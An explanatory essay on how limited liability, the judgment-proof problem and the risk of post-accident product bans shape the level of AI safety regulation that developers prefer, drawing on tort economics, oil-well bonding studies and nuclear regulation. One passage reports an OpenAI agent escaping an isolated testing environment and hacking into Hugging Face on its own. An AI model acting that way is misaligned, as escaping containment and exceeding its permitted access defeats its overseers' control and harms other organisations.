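# How limited liability and the risk of product bans shape the AI safety regulation that firms want

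## What it means for a firm to prefer a level of regulation

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they put into it. When the company harms people and a court orders it to pay, the victims can collect at most what the company is worth, and they bear any loss beyond that. This matters for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because the worst accidents that researchers and governments fear from advanced AI systems could cost more than the developer is worth.

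A firm is judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that, for wealthy firms, this matters only in large catastrophes. The leading AI developers are wealthy, so an ordinary lawsuit threatens them much as it would any other business. Their incentive to prevent harm weakens mainly for the disasters that would hurt the public most.

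After a catastrophe, lawmakers might also ban the firm's products, or effectively ban them with rules so expensive to follow that the products leave the market. The firm would then lose the profits it had expected from years of sales. So a firm can have reason to want weaker safety rules than the public needs, because it could not pay for a catastrophe, while the risk of a ban gives it reason to want stricter rules than it otherwise would. Working out how far these pressures cancel requires a definition of what it means for a firm to want a rule.

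### Harm to outsiders

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals used the company's Claude models to steal data for extortion. They reached systems at one airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also took data from a software provider that belonged to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic disrupted the activity. Most of the airline's passengers had presumably never bought anything from Anthropic, and they had no say in how carefully it guarded its models.

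Economists call a loss of this kind an external harm, or externality, because it falls on people outside the transaction. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a risky one, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer even without a legal rule. A passenger who buys nothing from the developer cannot create that incentive by paying less.

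In a larger attack, criminals might get around the safeguards on a developer's model and use it to bring down a payment network, costing millions of people who never bought the model money. The law has two broad ways to make the developer take account of those people.

### Liability after the event, regulation before it

The victims could sue the developer. Under negligence, the developer pays only if a court finds that it took less care than it should have. Care means whatever a firm spends or gives up to make accidents less likely or less harmful, such as testing a model for misuse before release. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Courts apply this rule mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

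In the simplest case that Shavell considers, where the injurer can pay in full and courts make no mistakes, strict liability and negligence produce the same level of care. The best level for society minimizes the cost of precautions plus the expected harm (the probability of an accident times the damage it does). For example, a filter that costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion attack from 1 percent to half a percent saves $25 million in expected harm, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, the developer buys the filter because it reduces the damages the developer expects to pay by $25 million. Under negligence, the developer buys it because, if an attack happened without it, a court would find the developer negligent and make it pay for the whole loss.

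The rules differ in how much of a risky activity they lead a firm to undertake. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can ignore that harm when it decides how much to produce. Shavell mentions research and development as conduct that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care. A court hearing the payment-network case could examine the developer's testing, but it would probably struggle to say whether the company should have built such a capable model or sold it so widely.

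Negligence is the more likely rule for AI in the United States. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo said that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lends this some support by describing how product liability, though called strict, has moved toward negligence for design and warning defects. But it still presents liability without fault as a viable path for AI. According to Axios, a European Union directive due in December 2026 will make it easier for people to win compensation for defective AI software.

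The payment network's users would have other difficulties in court. The developer might argue that the criminals who got around its safeguards broke the chain of causation, a defense that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) anticipates. The same article cites the *Bolam* case, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice accepted by a responsible body of professional opinion. Where courts apply that test, they judge the industry partly by its own usual practices.

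Someone also has to trace the attack to the model. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no liability rule can work without a record that links the harm to an actor. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the loss exceeds 50 percent (Shavell, *Liability for Accidents*, 2005). If the attackers had used several companies' models, that probability might not exceed 50 percent for any one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harms from AI, partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility.

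Regulation applies before anyone gets hurt. An agency could require every developer to test new models for usefulness in cyberattacks, and could penalize any firm that skipped the tests, whether or not an attack followed. Such a rule can constrain a firm that could never pay for the damage from an attack, and victims do not have to work out whose model harmed them. But the agency has to decide which precautions are worth their cost, and it will often know less about the model than the developer does.

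*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. For a catastrophic misuse of AI, the injurer's limited ability to pay and chance of escaping suit count against relying on liability alone, while the regulator's lack of knowledge counts against relying on rules alone. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes from a formal model that society generally gains from using both. A developer should therefore expect to face some mixture of lawsuits and rules, and its view of any proposed rule will depend on the lawsuits it would face without that rule.

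### Care, preference, public stance and the public interest

When people say that an AI company "supports regulation", they may be talking about its conduct, its interests or its lobbying. An example keeps these apart. Suppose the law can require every developer to test each new model for misuse in cyberattacks for a set number of weeks before release. For one imaginary firm, the numbers might look like this:

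| Term | Meaning | Weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Care | What the firm does now to make accidents less likely or less harmful | 3 |
| Preferred standard | The legal requirement that would leave the firm best off, with all its costs and risks counted | 5 |
| Public stance | What the firm says and lobbies for | 2 |
| Best standard for society | The requirement that would leave everyone, outsiders included, best off overall | 8 |

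The firm tests for three weeks because it would lose customers to faster rivals if it alone tested longer. It would gain from a five-week requirement, which would delay its rivals too and make an attack that closes the whole market less likely. In public it argues for two weeks because it expects lawmakers to settle on more than it asks for. Eight weeks would be best for society, because longer testing also protects people whose losses the firm would never have to pay for.

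The amount of testing a firm does can differ from the amount it wants the law to require and from the amount it endorses in public. A firm that already tests for six weeks might prefer a legal minimum of four, so that it can release a model quickly when a customer needs it. Another might endorse eight weeks in speeches because it is confident that no such law will pass. A company's good safety record is therefore weak evidence about the law it would like, and its testimony against a bill is weak evidence about how carefully it tests.

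A firm's preferred standard is defined by its interests, not by what its executives believe or feel. Some executives may want strict rules on moral grounds and may push the company to take more care, or to lobby for stricter rules, than would be best for its owners.

A firm may prefer some rule over none even if it does not fear a ban. Courts make errors, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argued in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that the resulting unpredictability discourages useful business. They argued that safety standards can help restore this business if compliance reduces or removes the threat of a lawsuit. A developer might accept five weeks of testing for protection from lawsuits alone.

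Measuring regulation in weeks of testing is a simplification, because actual laws also differ in who enforces them, the penalty for a violation, and whether an agency can stop a release. Two firms might prefer the same number of weeks and still disagree sharply about whether an agency should have that power.

### What triggers a ban, and what counts as best

The risk of a ban could move the firm's preferred standard closer to the one that is best for society, or further from it. In the example, the firm prefers five weeks and society needs eight, and limited liability accounts for part of the gap. The risk of a ban widens the gap if it makes the firm prefer less than five weeks and narrows it if it makes the firm prefer more, at least until the firm's preference passes eight.

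How the risk of a ban affects the standard a firm wants depends on what would trigger the ban. Suppose Congress would respond to the payment-network attack by outlawing all models with similar skills. This would be an accident-triggered ban, or backlash. Longer testing makes both the attack and the ban less likely, so a firm that fears for its future profits will want a stricter standard than it otherwise would.

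A legal response to an accident can go beyond damages and still stop well short of a ban. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The agent acted on its own, so OpenAI could not blame a criminal customer. California's attorney general sued in November, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He asked a judge to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up any profits from the practices the state considers risky. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

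A rule-triggered ban can happen without an accident, because the law that requires testing may also let an agency refuse a release, and the agency may then block useful models. A firm that expects this will want a weaker law, or none. Its fear of a ban then has the same effect as limited liability, which also makes firms want weaker regulation. A single law can involve both kinds of risk if the agency it creates would prevent some attacks but also block some models that would benefit the public.

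The answer also depends on what counts as best for society, because some bans do good. After the Deepwater Horizon accident and the BP oil spill, the US government imposed a moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Shavell (2011), in *Should BP Be Held Liable for Economic Losses Due to the Moratorium*, argued that BP should not have to pay for the economic losses from the moratorium. The spill led to the moratorium, but the moratorium was meant to avert a significant danger and might have been good for society on net. A ban on certain AI models after an attack could also benefit society, or it could take a valuable tool away from millions of users to remove a small risk.

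One yardstick, the first best, is the standard that would be best for society if regulators banned products only when a ban did more good than harm. The other, the constrained optimum, is the standard that is best if one takes as given that regulators tend to ban too readily.

If officials overreact to accidents, the public suffers the damage from an attack and also loses the use of a good product, which makes extra testing more valuable. The first best stays at eight weeks of testing, while the constrained optimum might rise to ten. If fear of backlash has raised the firm's preferred standard to nine weeks, the firm wants rules slightly stricter than the first best and slightly laxer than the constrained optimum.

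Suppose instead that the danger comes from the powers a new law would grant. The constrained optimum might then fall to six weeks, because each stricter version of the law puts more useful models at risk. The firm's fear of those powers might lower its preferred level from five weeks to four. That is four weeks below the first best, one week further than before, but only two weeks below the constrained optimum. Some of the firm's resistance to the law would reflect a loss that the public shares.

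The right benchmark for a decision depends on what the person deciding can change. Someone designing a new agency can try to make it less prone to banning useful products, so they can aim for the first best. A legislator voting on a testing rule for an existing agency has more reason to use the constrained optimum. But the constrained optimum is easier to abuse, because it rests on a claim that regulators ban products too readily, and a firm that wants weak rules gains from exaggerating that tendency.

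## How limited liability weakens a firm's incentive to prevent harm

A developer that could pay for a $5 billion attack would buy the $10 million filter from the earlier example, which cuts the chance of an attack from 1 percent to half a percent, but a developer worth only $1 billion would not. An attack would cost that developer $1 billion and its victims the other $4 billion, so the filter reduces the developer's expected loss by only half a percent of $1 billion, or $5 million. Because the filter costs more than that, the developer is better off without it, even though the public then faces twice the risk.

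### The judgment-proof model

Shavell (1986) analyzed this situation formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, Summers (1983) made the simpler assumption that a firm cares only about its expected costs and cannot buy insurance, which is enough to derive the main result.

Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and H the harm an accident would do. Let A be the firm's reachable assets, meaning what victims could collect from it. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Under strict liability, the firm chooses x to minimize

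x + p(x) × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The level of care that is best for society minimizes

x + p(x) × H

In both cases, it makes sense to keep spending until the last dollar of care reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. If −p′(x) stands for how much one more dollar lowers the probability of an accident, the two conditions are:

- For society: −p′(x) × H = 1
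- For the firm: −p′(x) × min(H, A) = 1

If the firm can pay for the full harm, it spends as much on care as society would want. If its assets, A, are smaller than the harm, H, it stops spending when −p′(x) equals 1/A, while society would want it to continue until −p′(x) falls to 1/H. With $20 billion in assets and $100 billion of possible harm, the firm stops when one more dollar would still prevent $5 of expected harm. A firm with very few assets may spend nothing on care, because even the first dollar would reduce its expected payout by less than a dollar.

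Suppose the chance of an accident in this $100 billion case is 1 percent if the firm spends nothing on care, and that every $35 million it spends halves the remaining chance. The results, rounded, are:

| | Best for society | What the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on care | $151 million | $70 million |
| Chance of an accident | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| Expected harm | $50 million | $252 million |
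| Care plus expected harm | $201 million | $322 million |

The firm would pay for only a fifth of the harm, so its own expected cost is about $120 million: $70 million for care and $50 million in damages. A law requiring it to spend $151 million on care would raise its cost to about $161 million. If nothing else affected its interests, the firm would want no requirement above the $70 million it already spends, even though the stricter law would save society $121 million.

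Care can also limit the damage from an accident, for example by helping a developer shut criminals out of a model quickly. A judgment-proof firm may have no financial reason to take this kind of care. Cutting the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion saves nothing for a firm with $20 billion in assets, which would lose everything either way.

Shavell showed that judgment-proof firms also take on too many risky projects. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility could never lose more than $100 million. In the example above, the firm would release a model that earned it $150 million, since its own expected cost is only $120 million. The release costs society $322 million, so society would be worse off unless other people gained a great deal from the model.

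A negligence rule can produce better incentives than strict liability, because a firm that takes as much care as courts require avoids all liability. If courts required $151 million of care in the example, any firm with more than about $37 billion in assets would comply, even one that could not pay for the full $100 billion of harm. Under strict liability, a firm with $37 billion would spend only about $100 million on care.

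This advantage is not guaranteed. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the ranking of the two rules reverses when care costs money. Shavell had assumed that it takes only effort. The advantage also depends on courts requiring the right precautions. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects courts to consider only whether an AI company used well-established safety practices.

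Most AI safety work costs money, and if a firm goes bankrupt, its victims cannot collect what it has already spent on testing. Care is therefore slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that this effect matters less when the harm is less likely. In the example, the discount is at most 1 percent.

A firm could insure itself against the harm it cannot pay for, but it has little reason to. If the firm with $20 billion bought full coverage against a $100 billion loss at a fair price, four-fifths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell proved that a firm concerned only with its expected costs will not buy such a policy voluntarily. Ordinary business insurance probably would not cover the loss either. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, existing policies almost certainly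 exclude losses from the failure of critical infrastructure, which would probably include a national payment network.

### Other reasons a firm may not pay

A rich firm can also escape paying for harm if its victims never catch it. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that economists had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms. They argue for separating injurers who are never caught (disappearing defendants) from those who cannot pay (judgment-proof ones).

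If victims win their case with only probability q, the firm chooses care to minimize x + p(x) × q × min(H, A). A developer worth $1 trillion that expects to lose half of such cases will treat a $5 billion attack as a $2.5 billion loss, and would do the same if it were wealthier.

Victims may find it especially hard to prove a case when an AI system causes the harm. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and hides this from the user. The victims may have no case against the user, who did nothing unreasonable. To win against the developer, they would have to identify a specific precaution that it failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, and there may be no such precaution.

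However, courts do not always need this much detail. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances without examining the data behind the decision. That reasoning would help most when an AI system did something obviously wrong and only one company could have been responsible.

Even when victims can prove who harmed them, the law may not compensate every loss. Courts are often reluctant to award damages to people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. If the payment network went down, shops that lost a week of sales might have no claim, although their losses would be part of H.

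A developer can reduce its liability further through terms of service that cap what a business customer can recover, though these terms cannot normally bind people who never agreed to them. Countries differ in how far they allow such caps. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) studies professionals who use AI, such as engineers and radiologists, and describes how mandatory law can stop them from setting a liability cap too low. German and Austrian law treat negotiated contracts differently from standard terms. Legislatures can also limit liability by statute, as some AI bills would do for developers.

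The worst disasters might leave nobody to sue, or no working court to hear the case. Liability gives a firm no reason to prevent these disasters, however rich the firm is, but it might still make them less likely indirectly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that if smaller catastrophes and human extinction have related causes, preventing the smaller ones should also make extinction less likely. The article also discusses the possibility that a government will rescue a firm or compensate its victims after a disaster. A firm that expects a rescue has less to lose than its assets would suggest.

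Of these limits on liability, only the firm's ability to pay depends on its wealth. Requiring a developer to hold more money would therefore do little about harms that victims cannot prove. Making those harms easier to prove would give a judgment-proof firm more reason to take care, but the firm would still never expect to pay more than A.

### Evidence from oil wells and factories

Early studies of judgment-proof firms mostly compared firms across states, industries or sizes. One study of toxic releases found fewer accidents in states with strict liability, except among the smallest firms. But small firms may also differ from large ones in experience or skill, so such comparisons cannot show that limited liability caused the difference.

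The economist Judson Boomhower found a better test in Texas. Oil and gas producers there can pollute groundwater, and a bankrupt producer can leave the cleanup to the state. In 2001 Texas began requiring all oil and gas producers to post bonds. Most small producers met such requirements by paying an insurer to cover environmental costs, up to a set amount, if they went out of business. Insurers charged more to producers with weak finances or bad safety records. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual license. Renewal dates depended on when each firm had first applied, so similar firms had to comply at different times for reasons unrelated to their safety.

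Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the requirement substantially improved environmental outcomes among small firms and reduced their production. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. In an earlier version, part of *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, Boomhower (2015) found that about 6 percent of producers left the market immediately, almost 70 percent above the normal rate. Those that left were mainly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut oil production by about 4 percent on average, while the largest 20 percent made no change. Well blowouts and violations of water protection rules fell substantially, and fewer departing firms left their wells unsealed.

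A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that water violations fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. This fits the theory well, because large drillers could already pay for most of the damage they might do, so the bonds should have changed little for them. But some of the improvement came from bad firms leaving the market, so the results do not show how much more careful the remaining firms became.

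The size of the effect in Texas is probably a poor guide to its size in AI. Texas had thousands of producers, most with less than $2 million in annual revenue, and insurers could judge them by their past violations. There are only a few leading AI developers, and insurers have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate their risk. The more useful lesson from Texas is that a firm's incentive to prevent harm depends on how large the harm would be relative to its wealth. A large AI company may resemble a large driller when it faces an ordinary lawsuit, but a small one when it considers a disaster that would cost several times what it owns.

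Firms can also move risks to companies that cannot pay. Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four US states from 1992 to 2023. According to a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), owners disproportionately sold their low-value wells to small firms. Five years after a sale, wells that no longer produced were 5 percentage points less likely to be properly sealed than similar unsold wells. Some sales had a more innocent purpose, since small firms with lower costs can keep a well profitable for longer. An AI developer could similarly leave its riskiest applications to small partners, but this would protect it only if courts did not trace the harm back to its model.

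Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a legal change in the opposite direction, which gave companies more protection. The US hazardous waste law known as Superfund makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before *United States v. Bestfoods*, courts in some parts of the country held a parent company responsible for a bankrupt subsidiary's site if the parent could control the subsidiary. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that the parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly operated the site.

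Plants in those parts of the country gained protection, while plants in places that already had a narrow rule did not. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared how pollution changed in the two groups and found that the extra protection increased toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. The working paper, Akey and Appel (2020), covers 6,953 parent companies and compares plants that have the same parent and plants that use the same chemicals. It reports that the affected plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Their output and employment showed no detectable change, so the increase in pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production.

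The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were closer to being unable to pay. This is the strongest sign that limited liability was the cause, because a parent gains nothing from the ruling if its subsidiary can cover the cleanup. The increase was also concentrated among parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, and among firms whose executives' pay rewarded them for volatile returns.

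This evidence is closer to the situation of a large AI company, because it covers parent companies with thousands of plants between them and isolates the effect of changing who pays. A technology company that put its AI business in a separate subsidiary might gain similar protection. But an AI developer can only guess at the chance of a catastrophe, whereas a factory that buries waste knows it is polluting. The 5 to 9 percent increase also can't be used to predict what happens when the potential harm far exceeds a firm's assets, because the ruling changed only one route to holding a parent liable and Superfund cleanups cost $43 million on average.

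### Whether AI developers could pay

Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages. That is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, not an estimate of how much harm an AI accident could do.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay the damages, assuming that victims could collect from the whole company and not just from a subsidiary. When Trout wrote in 2025, each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and in revenue, and investors valued each at more than $1 trillion.

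Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt many of the startups. Investors valued Mistral at about $6 billion, Scale AI at about $13 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. Most of these companies' assets were algorithms, brands and the skills of their staff, which are hard to sell in bankruptcy. Staff can also leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Trout thought Anthropic was the most likely of these startups to survive by raising more money.

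OpenAI was harder to classify. It reached a valuation of $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion in 2024, and it probably did not have $20 billion in cash. Its investors might have provided the money to keep it in business, or they might have tried to pull their money out. Trout judged xAI to be financially safer, partly because its owner, Elon Musk, had a personal fortune of about $374 billion. But limited liability normally prevents victims from collecting from an owner's personal fortune, so Musk's fortune would have helped them only if he had chosen to put more money into the company.

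A startup's valuation can greatly exceed what its victims could collect. Investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, mainly because they hoped for future profits. A major disaster could end those hopes before any court awarded damages.

Those future profits also give the owners something to lose, and Trout criticizes the judgment-proof model for ignoring them. A firm's continuation value, V, is the present value of the profits it expects if it stays in business. If an accident would bankrupt the firm and cost its owners all of these profits, they will choose care to minimize x + p(x) × (A + V). Suppose the firm with $20 billion in assets also had a continuation value of $80 billion. Its owners would then have $100 billion to lose and would choose the $151 million of care that is best for society, although victims could still collect only $20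 billion.

The desire to survive can make a firm more or less careful, depending on what is most likely to put it out of business, according to a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that Trout describes. If the main danger is an accident, the firm may take even more care than is best for society. If the main danger is low profits, it may take less care than the judgment-proof model predicts, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Trout thinks many AI startups fit the second case, since they are losing money and worry more about falling behind their rivals than about a rare catastrophe.

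People at AI companies also have goals besides money. Trout asks whether Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. Trout's gut answer is no, which he takes as a sign that other factors matter more than judgment-proofness. But this is a thought experiment, not evidence, and the same answer could equally suggest that these executives pay little attention to lawsuits of any size. Their other goals could also make them more or less cautious, since someone who fears causing a disaster may slow down, while someone who believes that the winner of the AI race will decide humanity's future may hurry.

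How much future profits help depends on the size of the disaster. If each death counts as $10 million of harm, which is in the region of the values that US regulators use, an AI-assisted pandemic that killed 100,000 people would do $1 trillion of harm. Trout puts the entire surplus of US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. The table shows the largest share of a harm that owners could bear if they lost everything their company was worth, including its future profits:

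| Harm | Company worth $20 billion | Company worth $60 billion | Company worth $300 billion | Company worth $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 20% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 6% | 30% | 100% |

At early 2025 valuations, Anthropic's owners could have borne at most 6 percent of a $1 trillion harm and OpenAI's at most 30 percent. Startup valuations can change quickly, but a company could pay in full only if it were worth $1 trillion and could turn all of that value into money for victims. The four large listed companies could not pay from their net assets alone, but they might be able to by selling shares if the shares held their value after the disaster.

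This helps explain a disagreement between Trout and Weil. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that judgment-proofness is not the AI industry's most important incentive problem, and contrasts this view with Weil's work and Trout's earlier work, which treat it as the main one. Trout's conclusion is reasonable for a $20 billion liability, which most of the largest developers could probably pay or raise the money to pay. Weil wants to rely heavily on liability to make AI safe, and argues in *The case for AI liability* that strict liability makes companies bear the full social cost of what they do, but this is true only of harms they can pay for. For a startup facing a harm of $1 trillion, Weil's emphasis on judgment-proofness seems right, because even a company with a great deal to lose would leave most of the cost to its victims.

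## When regulators ban useful products or make them too costly to sell

Victims of a disaster cannot collect the profits a firm would have earned in later years, but a regulator can eliminate those profits by banning the firm's product. A company that would lose little from one more lawsuit may therefore still lose a great deal from a ban.

### Forms of ban

The most severe ban makes a product illegal to sell or use anywhere in a country. A suspension stops sales until the firm fixes a problem or an investigation ends. A regulator can keep a product from ever reaching customers by refusing to license it, and some proposals in Congress would give the federal government a similar power over new AI models. Lawmakers can also ban a product for one purpose, such as therapy, and leave it legal for everything else.

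A rule can remove a product from the market without banning it. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year selling a version of its model to hospitals, and a new rule requires $60 million a year of testing and record-keeping. The developer will stop selling to hospitals. A rival that earns $200 million from them will stay, with less competition than before. If no developer earns more than $60 million, hospitals lose the product altogether.

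Bans are hard to count because firms may withdraw an application before the regulator refuses it. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found no rejected applications for nuclear reactor licences in the United States. When an application failed, the electric utility had withdrawn it. But some utilities withdrew because they expected a refusal. They cancelled reactors at Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City after the regulator's staff indicated that they were unlikely to get a licence.

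AI companies have also withdrawn products, both voluntarily and under orders. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies the responses described in thousands of news reports about AI incidents. It distinguishes disabling a feature, pausing a system in one region, a regulator's order, and exclusion from a market, though one event can involve several of these. In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. In 2020 several technology companies announced that they would voluntarily stop selling facial recognition to the police.

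### How a ban differs from damages

Damages rise with the harm, H, up to the value of the firm's reachable assets, A. A ban costs the owners some or all of the firm's continuation value, V, which depends on how profitable the product would have been. If V is $80 billion, a permanent ban costs the owners $80 billion whether the accident did $1 billion of harm or $100 billion.

The length of the ban matters a great deal. If profits would have been steady and customers come back afterwards, a ban that lasts T years destroys a share of V equal to 1 − e^(−rT), where r is the rate at which the owners discount future profits. At a rate of 10 percent a year, the shares are:

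| Length of ban | Share of continuation value lost |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8% |
| 1 year | 9.5% |
| 5 years | 39% |
| Permanent | 100% |

These figures are too low for a firm whose customers would switch to a rival permanently, or one that must keep raising money from investors to survive. Several AI startups could fit both descriptions. A ban on the whole industry would at least not help a firm's rivals take its customers.

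Users bear part of the cost of a ban. Consumer surplus, C, is what users gain from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay $100 a month for a model that costs $20 loses $80 of value each month if the model is banned, less whatever they gain from the next best tool. Suppose the lost surplus comes to $200 billion over the years in which the firm would have earned its $80 billion. A permanent ban costs the firm and its users $280 billion in total, so it benefits society only if it prevents more than $280 billion of expected harm to other people. Nobody receives the value lost to a ban, whereas damages go to the firm's victims.

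A ban can also hit firms that did nothing wrong. When one reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the reactor next to it was undamaged and already shut for refuelling. According to a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency did not let it restart until 1985. The NRC also stopped issuing operating licences to other companies' finished plants for almost a year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts something similar in AI, where one developer's carelessness could damage the whole industry's reputation and make the industry shrink sharply. A ban after such an accident might cost careful developers money even though negligence law would not hold them liable for it.

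### Why regulators might ban too much, or too little

Suppose a new AI model would bring $10 billion of benefits, with some chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Society gains from allowing it if the chance of harm is below 10 percent. Suppose also that the public would blame the regulator for all of the harm but give it credit for only a tenth of the benefits. A regulator that weighs the blame against the credit will block the model unless the chance of harm is below 1 percent. If the chance is between 1 and 10 percent, the regulator will block a model that society would be better off allowing.

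Regulators get more blame for allowing a harmful product than for blocking a useful one, because the victims of an accident are visible, while people who would have gained from a blocked product often don't know it. Economists have studied this problem mostly in medicine. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly outside the United States, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half. He concluded that patients lost more from missing or delayed drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that new drugs also became rarer in countries without the law, so other causes probably explain part of the fall.

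The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains the caution of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by its concern for its reputation. If the agency approves a drug it should have rejected, it cannot undo the injuries or easily win back the trust it loses, whereas it can still approve a delayed drug later. Patients who know what they are missing can also put pressure on the agency to avoid delay. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter found that the FDA moved faster on drugs for diseases that received more press coverage or had wealthier patient organizations.

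This suggests that regulators will find it easier to block an AI model before release than to take away one that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people would notice if a popular chatbot disappeared, and many would complain, whereas hardly anyone would miss a model they had never tried.

Regulators can also be too lenient. In the example above, a regulator that counted all of the benefits but only half of the harm would allow models with up to a 20 percent chance of harm. It might do this if the industry had persuaded it that the risks were exaggerated. Drug companies agreed to pay fees to the FDA in return for legal deadlines on its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the analysis.

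Early regulation of nuclear power was even friendlier to the industry. Until the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making it safe. Benson describes a "uranium triangle" of the commission, the utilities and a sympathetic congressional committee, all of which benefited from the arrangement. During hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, activists accused the commission of intimidating staff who had doubts about safety. The hearings damaged the commission's credibility and contributed to Congress's decision to abolish it and give responsibility for safety to a new agency, the NRC. Lenient regulation of AI could end the same way, with the industry's opponents using evidence of past leniency to win much stricter rules.

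### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Three Mile Island is the usual example of an accident that ruined an industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by tightening operator training and licensing, studying more closely the small failures that could grow into large ones, and assigning at least two resident inspectors to every plant. Utilities had to plan how to evacuate everyone within 10 miles of a plant. The industry began to police its own members. Polls showed that support for nuclear power had fallen significantly, although most people did not want to close existing plants.

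None of this amounted to a ban. The pause in licensing ended in February 1980, and the NRC issued its first new full-power licence that August and more than 40 others over the next nine years. But utilities had started all these plants before the accident. After 1978 the NRC received no applications to build new reactors until September 2007, the date given in *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (Davis 2011).

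One of the new rules, which required evacuation planning, did help to keep a finished plant from operating. The NRC could not force state governments to take part in the planning, so a state that opposed a reactor could try to block it by refusing. New York did this to the Shoreham plant on Long Island, arguing that nobody could evacuate the island in time. The owner eventually agreed never to operate the plant in return for concessions from the state. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across its border in New Hampshire. The NRC decided in 1988 to judge a utility's own plan if a state would not cooperate, and Seabrook received its licence in 1990.

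Seabrook had cost more than $6 billion, while the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts, licensed in 1960, had cost about $39 million. Seabrook was much larger, but before adjusting for inflation it still cost more than 20 times as much per unit of capacity. How much of this increase came from regulation, and how much of that regulation came from the accident?

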